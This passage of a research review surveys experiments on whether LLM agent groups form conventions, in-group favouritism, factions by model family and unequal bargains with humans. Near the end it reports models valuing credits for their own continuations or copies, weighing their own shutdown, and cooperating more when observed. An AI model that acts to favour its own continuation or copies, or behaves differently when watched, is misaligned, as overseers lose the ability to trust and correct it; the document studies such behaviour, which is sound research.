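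Some letters won far more often than others. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, all four models chose each about half the time on their first move. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents settled on M, as did 26 of 40 groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. This happened because of how agents respond to their history. After one interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. If agents did only this, a mismatched pair would swap letters, and the group's totals would never change. The imbalance appeared at the third choice. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M 85 percent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time.

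Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge even when individual agents have none, although the individual agents are unbiased only in their first choice. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded how likely a single agent was to choose each of two words after every possible history, 1,365 in all, and used these probabilities to simulate whole groups. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create a preference where there was none. A Llama 3.1 agent on its own preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

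Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for some models and word pairs and about 10,000 for others. The words only gave the agents something to coordinate on, so a group that settled on "gay" was not treating anyone better or worse.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many of these agents it took to overturn an established convention.

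| Model | To overturn M, the letter groups tended to reach | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None needed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar spread among small models that anyone can download. Conventions formed with ten of the 12 models, and he tested committed minorities of 10 to 40 percent on nine of them. A minority of 20 percent overturned the convention in at least half the runs for two models. Two more models required 30 percent, and three required 40 percent. No minority tested was large enough for the other two. The threshold of about a quarter in the human experiment is therefore a poor predictor of the threshold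 for a given model.

His agents may also have agreed partly because they all saw the names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, groups still always agreed with seven of the eight models, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list from the start.

An agent in a naming game earns the same whichever name the agents settle on. These experiments are therefore close to the cases David Lewis considered, where people's interests coincide, so they can't show whether one group of agents would accept a smaller payoff than another.

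### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Language models learn from text that includes papers about naming games. The sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argue that the models may therefore recognise the game and reproduce its known result. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game, gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and predicted rapid convergence on one choice.

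Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the model was describing a game between two players. They asked several models, five times each, whether they faced one player or a whole population, and the answer was always one player. If each pair stuck with its first success, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree. They also note that Llama 3.1 agents changed their convention from Q to M even when everyone had agreed on Q and no committed agents were present, although models' answers favour repeating a successful choice as the best strategy.

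This is a good answer to the objection that the agents recite a known outcome, but training data can still shape the result. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned only to predict text. It had almost no initial preference between two random strings, but by its second choice it picked one of them 63 percent of the time. Its uneven response to earlier choices must have come from its training on text, even if no text described this game.

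This objection is more serious for games in which interests conflict. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses it. If the second player refuses, both normally get nothing. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that in informal tests most models claimed to base their choices in this game on published research. Bin Tareaf changed the game so that a player who refused got 40 points out of 100. One model, Qwen3-32B, refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, even though it would have got more by refusing. People switch from refusing to accepting at a similar point in the ordinary game.

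### What does a bare label do?

Like the boys in Tajfel's minimal-group experiments, LLM agents have favoured their own group even when the groups were meaningless. According to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), the earlier studies that found this all used tasks in which the agent lost nothing by giving points away. Chen compares such a task with one in which the agent can keep the points, using 15 OpenAI models and, in a smaller set of tests, three of Anthropic's Claude models.

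A typical society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. By the end, each agent has a log of about 30 events, which records who gave what to whom and which groups the giver and recipient belonged to. It then makes separate decisions with or without the log, and with the labels visible or hidden. Chen measures favouritism as the points an agent gives to the candidate from its own group minus those it gives to the other candidate.

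In the free task, agents must give away all ten points. In this task, showing labels to gpt-4.1-mini agents with no history raised favouritism by 6.23 points, and adding a history raised it by only another 0.42. When agents could keep points, labels raised favouritism by 1.84 points and a history added another 3.77. The effect of labels shrank in every model where it had been larger than 3 points in the free task.

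Some of this change comes from how the measure works. An agent that keeps four points has only six to divide, so the gap between the two candidates is bound to shrink. Most models also kept much less for themselves once they had a history, which leaves more points for their own group. The comparison still casts doubt on the free task, because an agent that can't keep anything has little to do except act on the label. Deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share that gave all ten points to one candidate from more than half to a quarter.

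The history effect was positive on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and reached about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of them. It grew with the number of rounds and extended to strangers who had a label but no record. But on the smaller models it depended heavily on wording. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the effect on gpt-4.1-mini disappeared. The effect remained sizeable under all four wordings on only nine stronger models. The main comparisons also used only eight societies for each model and task.

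### Do agents copy what their group does?

Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what agents learn from a history. In the first, both groups favoured themselves. In the second, everyone split evenly. In the third, which Chen calls a counter-norm, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, groups favoured themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. The table gives favouritism when agents could keep points and the labels were hidden. A negative number means the outsider got more.

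| Model | Groups favour themselves | Even splits | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group when they had seen their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents conform to observed behaviour and have no fixed attachment to their group. The result is also evidence against the agents reciting minimal-group research, which would lead them to favour their own side. When an individual's record conflicted with the group pattern, the 11 stronger OpenAI models followed the record and the four smallest followed the pattern.

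GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in societies that formed without a script. Every agent began with even splits, so each saw only even splits and continued them. But when Chen gave it a log of groups favouring themselves, it favoured its own group too. It responded strongly to what others had done and hardly at all to its own past choices.

Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in unscripted societies. It copied its group's generosity to outsiders to some extent but barely copied favouritism towards its own group. An even split in a new society therefore doesn't show whether a model would resist favouritism or readily pick it up.

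The conformity explanation also predicts how agents react when members of their own group mistreat them. In another script, two members of an agent's group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. On 12 of 15 models, the agent then gave less even to members who had taken no part, and mostly kept the points. On nearly every model, a public reprimand by the rest of the group restored the agent's stated sense of belonging better than an apology or repayment did. Contrary to another of the explanation's predictions, agents who saw a member of their group share a prize did not become more generous to the group as a whole.

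### Favouritism or a convention?

In Chen's unscripted societies, each group either favoured itself or split evenly. As in Tajfel's experiments, this is at most favouritism, because neither group followed a rule that disadvantaged its own members.

Unequal wealth did not produce deference either. In a version with three groups, one started out rich, one in the middle and one poor. Poor agents favoured their own group more than rich agents did, and on 11 of 15 models the poor group gained more over the ten rounds. Few agents switched groups when offered the chance to do so for free.

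The counter-norm comes closest to a convention that the disadvantaged follow. Its agents gave more to outsiders because they had seen their own group do so, even though they could have kept the points. If greens favoured greens and yellows also favoured greens, a new yellow agent might well do the same. In the demand game, by contrast, a yellow gives way because she would lose the deal if she refused. Conformity could therefore preserve an unequal rule that self-interest alone would not. But Chen wrote the history these agents saw, and no society in the study developed the counter-norm unscripted.

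Messi Lee reached different conclusions about LLM agents in two papers from 2026. According to Chen, Lee repeatedly showed and hid group labels over 500 turns in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* and found that trust within groups reinforced itself. Some favouritism persisted when the labels were hidden, and Lee treated it as a bias that ordinary audits miss. Chen suspected that the agents were recognising individuals they had dealt with before. When Chen hid the labels and also gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models. This is a strong objection to Lee's interpretation of the favouritism under hidden labels, but it doesn't rule out trust that builds up while labels are visible.

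Lee's other paper, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, reports that LLM agents reproduce the minimal-group effect. Chen's comparison suggests that the size of this effect depends on the free task. As Chen describes them, neither paper shows a disadvantaged group accepting less.

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, study trust and opinion instead of points. Their simulations contain 100 simple learners that discuss yes-or-no questions, and each learner keeps an estimate of how far it trusts every other. Agreement increases trust. A learner moves towards the opinions of those it trusts and away from the opinions of those it distrusts. The physicists write *h* for how strongly a listener agrees with a message, with negative values for disagreement. They then give some listeners a prejudice of strength *b*:

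perceived agreement = *h* + *b* if the speaker has the same label, and *h* − *b* if not

Suppose a listener mildly disagrees with a message (*h* = −0.3) and *b* is 0.5. It treats the message as agreement (0.2) if the speaker shares its label and as strong disagreement (−0.8) if not. Its trust therefore rises in the first case and falls in the second, even though the message is the same.

The outcome depends on both the strength of the prejudice and how many learners have it.

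| Prejudice | What the population does |
|---|---|
| Absent or very rare | Splits into two hostile camps unrelated to the labels |
| Moderate and widespread | Splits by label in both trust and opinion |
| Strong, but in only about half the learners | Splits by label in trust but not in opinion |
| Reversed and common | Tends to distrust its own label and trust the other, without forming stable camps |

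In the model by Caticha and colleagues, the labels never mattered without prejudice, whereas in the model by Axtell and colleagues, unprejudiced agents can come to treat the two groups differently. The prejudice in Caticha and colleagues' equation also works the same way for both labels, so neither group systematically defers to the other. Their model explains how individual bias can divide a population, but not where the bias comes from or why one side would accept less.

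Caticha and colleagues checked part of the model against a real language model. They gave it evidence about an invented question, told it how accurate another analyst had been, and measured how the analyst's opinion changed its own. The change went in the predicted direction in 95 percent of 550 measurements, and a similar test of trust matched the prediction in 86 percent of 712. These tests covered opinion and trust in general, not prejudice based on labels, and the simulations did not include a population of LLM agents.

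### Can learning algorithms settle on unequal bargains?

*Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) comes closer to an unequal convention, but it uses mathematical models without LLM agents. In its hiring market, firms and candidates bargain over the gain from a job. All candidates are equally productive, and each side is equally likely to make the first offer. If an offer fails, the two sides can keep bargaining over a smaller gain, or pay a cost to look for someone else.

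Kamp and Fish prove that such a market can have equilibria in which one type of candidate gets much less than another. Suppose the two types are equally common, the gain shrinks by 10 percent with each further round, and a candidate who leaves a match loses 40 percent of the value of finding a new one. Their formulas then allow an equilibrium in which one type gets about 71 percent of the gain and the other about 8 percent. Candidates of the second type accept this because everyone expects them to, so refusing would not bring a better offer.

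The disadvantaged also follow this convention. The theorem shows that the convention can last, but not that a market would reach it. It also defines the two types as playing different strategies, so it doesn't explain how a visible label could have separated them.

Kamp and Fish then use a simpler game, with one firm and one candidate, to ask whether algorithms could learn unequal bargains. Both sides use the same standard learning rule. At each step, each side picks the strategy that would have done best against the opponent's past moves, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference point.

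In one example, a firm bargains separately with two candidates for up to two rounds and begins by offering each of them half of the gain. The algorithms choose among claims in steps of, say, 5 percent. One candidate's algorithm starts out willing to accept 5 percent. The other starts by insisting on 95 percent and, if the firm refuses, would offer the firm only about 6 percent in the next round. The first candidate ends up with 5 percent and the second with 95 percent, even though they are equally productive and learn in the same way.

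The inequality comes from the starting values and how the algorithm breaks ties between equally good strategies. These would disadvantage a whole group only if its members tended to start with lower claims, perhaps because a designer had based the starting values on past wages. This would resemble Weisbuch's finding that learning can preserve an initial disadvantage.

LLM agents may not bargain like these algorithms. In Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game, a model that refused an offer was guaranteed 40 points. Only one of the 12 models consistently refused offers below 40 and accepted offers of 40 or more, and it was the only one trained to reason at length. Another accepted every offer, even one of 10. An agent like that might accept the smaller share whatever the other agent's label, so a low payoff alone would not show that it had learned a convention that gives its group less.

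## Could AI agents build class norms around humans, other models and copies?

Most of these experiments use group names that have no meaning outside the experiment. Deployed AI agents, however, may have information about whether a partner is a person, a model from a particular family (such as GPT, Gemini or Claude), or a copy of themselves. Any of these categories could serve as the tag in a discriminatory convention.

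### Do agents favour AI over humans?

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) reports a minimal-group experiment with 64 agents, all based on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. In each trial, an agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, the first column gave 18 points to a member of the agent's own group and 6 to an outsider, and the seventh gave them 12 each. When the other group also consisted of agents, the average choice was column 4.2, or about 15 points for the insider and 9 for the outsider. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the average was column 6.7, an almost even split. The pattern was the same in two other tables, where favouritism took more points from the outsider or fewer. Some favouritism returned when agents came to doubt that the other group was human.

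Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm about humans that restrains its favouritism. But they cast every agent as a boarding-school pupil, so an agent may not have classed human pupils as outsiders. The agents also lost nothing by showing favouritism, and Chen found that bare labels have a larger effect in such tasks.

Agents may also follow other AI systems more readily than they follow people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 freely downloadable models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The table shows how often a model switched from its own answer to theirs.

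| Who gave the wrong answer | Model adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models of its own family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, for models of other families | 6.9% |
| Its own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed AI assistants more than they followed unlabelled participants, but the difference between humans and unlabelled participants was not significant. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the figure for unlabelled participants halved to 6.7 percent, and most of the group effects were no longer significant.

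Averaged over the three kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7 percent of the time. This rose to 21.4 percent when a single participant from the other group gave the correct answer.

In O'Connor's household models, men copy men and women copy women, which helps the two groups settle into different behaviour. A tendency to follow AI systems could have the same effect among agents, although the AI models that showed this tendency were answering questions rather than bargaining.

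Models can also treat human and AI work differently when neither is labeled. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same product or scientific paper, one written by a person and one by a model. In a larger version published in 2025, all five models tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges did so 36 percent of the time, as Żatuchin (2026) reports in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. For scientific papers, the models may have written better descriptions, since human assistants in the 2024 version also preferred GPT-4's abstracts 60 percent of the time.

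A person can gain this advantage by having a model write the description, which is easier than changing race or caste. Laurito and colleagues warn that people could effectively have to pay for access to a model to take part in the market. If only AI agents had access to the best models, people could be shut out. But the experiment shows a bias rather than a convention, because the sellers never responded to the models' choices.

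### Do agents split by model family?

Developers often combine models from several companies in one system, and the agents may learn each other's model family from names or message headers. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families into two cooperative games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted to remove one another until only a few remained. All agents shared a goal, and none gained by helping its own family. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others of its choice.

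The researchers call a group factional if it passes two tests. The first is whether agents follow others with the same label more than those with a different one. If agent A sends its vote to B in five rounds, and B casts that vote in the next round four times, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.8. If links average 0.6 within families and 0.3 between them, the ratio is 2, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean no preference. For the second test, an algorithm finds clusters of agents that tend to agree, without using the labels. A score then measures how well the clusters match the labels, from about 0 for a match no better than chance to 1 for a perfect match.

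The table gives this score for groups of nine agents, three from each family.

| What agents saw, and what the clusters were compared with | Electing a leader | Removing agents |
|---|---|---|
| No labels; true families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names; true families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| False family names; the false names | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| False family names; true families | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Agents formed factions based on the displayed family name, even when it was false. Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with family names and in none of the 12 without them. They also appeared when the researchers replaced the names with colours, so the reputation of a particular model can't fully explain them.

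The success rate fell from 96 percent without labels to 81 percent with them, and groups took 30 percent more rounds on average. In a group of nine, a leader needed seven votes, one more than two whole families had, so the group could not elect anyone while each camp backed its own candidate. Labels helped in the household game because the partners had to take different roles, but these agents had to agree on one leader, so a label that divided them made agreement harder.

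Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family names from the agents but recording them in the software that assigns their work, so the operator can still check whether one family does worse. Hiding names may work less well between humans and AI, because the models in the product experiment reacted to the writing alone.

These factions are not classes, because all agents succeeded or failed together. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides evidence on bargaining between model families. In it, 25 models played 38 games, including demand games. Anthropic's models claimed between 32 and 41 percent of the resource, and OpenAI's newest models claimed more. If a partner learned that one family nearly always claims 40 percent, it would do best to claim the other 60 percent.

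The result would be an unequal split by label. It would be closer to statistical discrimination because it would start from a real difference in behaviour, whereas greens and yellows start out alike. Affonso did not show that such a split emerges, and his sample prompt told models only that they faced "another player".

A family name can also become a misleading clue to how a model will behave when developers replace it with a newer one. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5 percent. Cooperation rose between Google's models, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

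### Do agents care about their copies?

Models can strongly favour their own name, but this depends on which model they identify as. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model matched good and bad words with its own name or a rival's. On ChatGPT's website, 98 percent of GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini. Through OpenAI's programming interface, with no instruction identifying the model, the figure was 53 percent, close to chance. It rose to 94 percent when the researchers told the model it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2 percent when they told it that it was Gemini.

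Models don't clearly favour their own writing when nobody tells them which text is theirs. Using data from the 2025 version of Laurito and colleagues' experiment, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected from its appeal to all models and their general taste for model-written text. This difference was not significant, and a 10-point difference would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

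A preference for a name doesn't show how an agent would treat another running copy of itself. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish two reasons an agent might help a copy: it may value the copy's success for its own sake, or the copy may be likely to share its goals or return the favour. Both usually lead to the same behaviour. But if the copy's reward were opposed to the agent's own, an agent that valued the copy's success should still help, while one that cooperated only for its own benefit should stop.

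To separate practical reasons for helping another instance from favouring instances that seem closer, researchers placed models on a fictional platform where each instance paid 10 credits per round and shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and another instance. The prompt called the other instance either the model's "continuation" or a "fork", and in both cases said that it had the model's entire context up to that point. The practical reasons for helping were the same, so a difference in behaviour suggests that the model favours an instance that seems closer to itself.

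GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation or a fork of itself as highly as its own. But it often accepted its own shutdown if a continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, and almost never did so for a fork. It was also more generous with both credits and preferred tasks when future partners would see its choices, which suggests that it cooperated partly for its own benefit. GLM 5.3, from another developer, showed a similar mix of motives.

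Claude Fable 5.1 was about as generous to unrelated models as to copies, whether or not its choices were public. It favoured copies mainly when the prompt said that the scenario would run many times and that a model would be scored on its average credits. Valuing copies more is a sensible strategy in that case, because copies are likely to make the same choice.

Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' behaviour can change dramatically with the framing of the task. The difference between "continuation" and "fork" is an example, so these results are a poor guide to how the same models would act in a real market.

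Copies might also be better than people at resisting an unfair convention. This is an untested inference from the model by Hwang and colleagues, in which large groups struggle to resist because their members decide independently. If copies resisted 10 percent of the time and always made the same choice, they would all resist together in one period in ten, however many there were. Actual copies often choose differently because they have different histories and their replies are partly random.

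### Has anyone found a stable unequal split?

None of these experiments shows a stable unequal split between humans and AI agents. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) comes closest, but it does not show one either. In this study, 2,234 people in the United States bargained in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, the players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two of them could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision. The table gives the results for groups with both labels.

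| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88% | 84% |
| Average earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less, mostly because they got worse terms in the agreements they joined. They earned less even when all three players agreed. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so people who let an AI bargain for them might have a similar loss.

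The gap hardly changed over the ten rounds, and there is little sign that repeated bargaining created it. The opening offers suggest that people already favoured humans when they arrived. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI made a similar distinction, but they couldn't see their own label, so they had no reason to defer as members of the disadvantaged group.

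An actual AI agent might also have asked for more or less than these people did. If AI agents treated humans and AI equally, as they did in the human version of Wang and colleagues' task, but people favoured one another, people would end up with more. That would be one-sided favouritism unless the agents also learned to claim less from people because people claimed more from them.

### Which ingredients are present?

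The models of class formation suggest five things to look for.

| Ingredient | Humans and AI agents | Model families | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible labels | Yes, and writing style can reveal the difference | If the system shows them | If the agent is told |
| Repeated bargaining | Only with people behind both labels | Yes, but no sign that agents saw family labels | Not tested |
| Claims that depend on the label | People offer less to "AI" | Not shown | Agents choose different allocations, but don't bargain |
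| Unequal outside options | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Unequal learning speed | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Outside options probably differ between people and AI agents. An agent that can easily contact hundreds of sellers loses less from a failed deal than a person who needs an afternoon to find another seller. But an agent instructed to buy something today may lose more.

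Learning speed is harder to judge. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed until its developer updates it, so models might adapt more slowly than the people they deal with. The cultural Red King effect would then favour the models in some games, such as the one with claims of 40 and 60, and people could learn to give way to AI agents. This inference is untested, and models may not adapt more slowly than people, because agents with a memory changed their choices within a few interactions in the naming games.

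The effect also depends on how a group's members bargain at the start, and training shapes how a model bargains before its first interaction. If fewer than a third of AI agents began by claiming 60, people would instead learn to claim 60 when bargaining with them. The modest claims of Anthropic's models fit this possibility. So does a comparison in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025). Language models made cautious, conceding offers that other models usually accepted, while people made offers that followed norms of fairness and were rejected more often. But people and models bargained only within their own groups, where they achieved similar total gains, so the comparison doesn't show who would get more if they bargained with each other.

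A developer could also end such a convention much faster than a human group could, by changing every copy of a model at once. In the game with claims of 30, 50 and 70, the critical mass was 29 percent of the disadvantaged group. A single widely used model could account for more than that share of AI agents.
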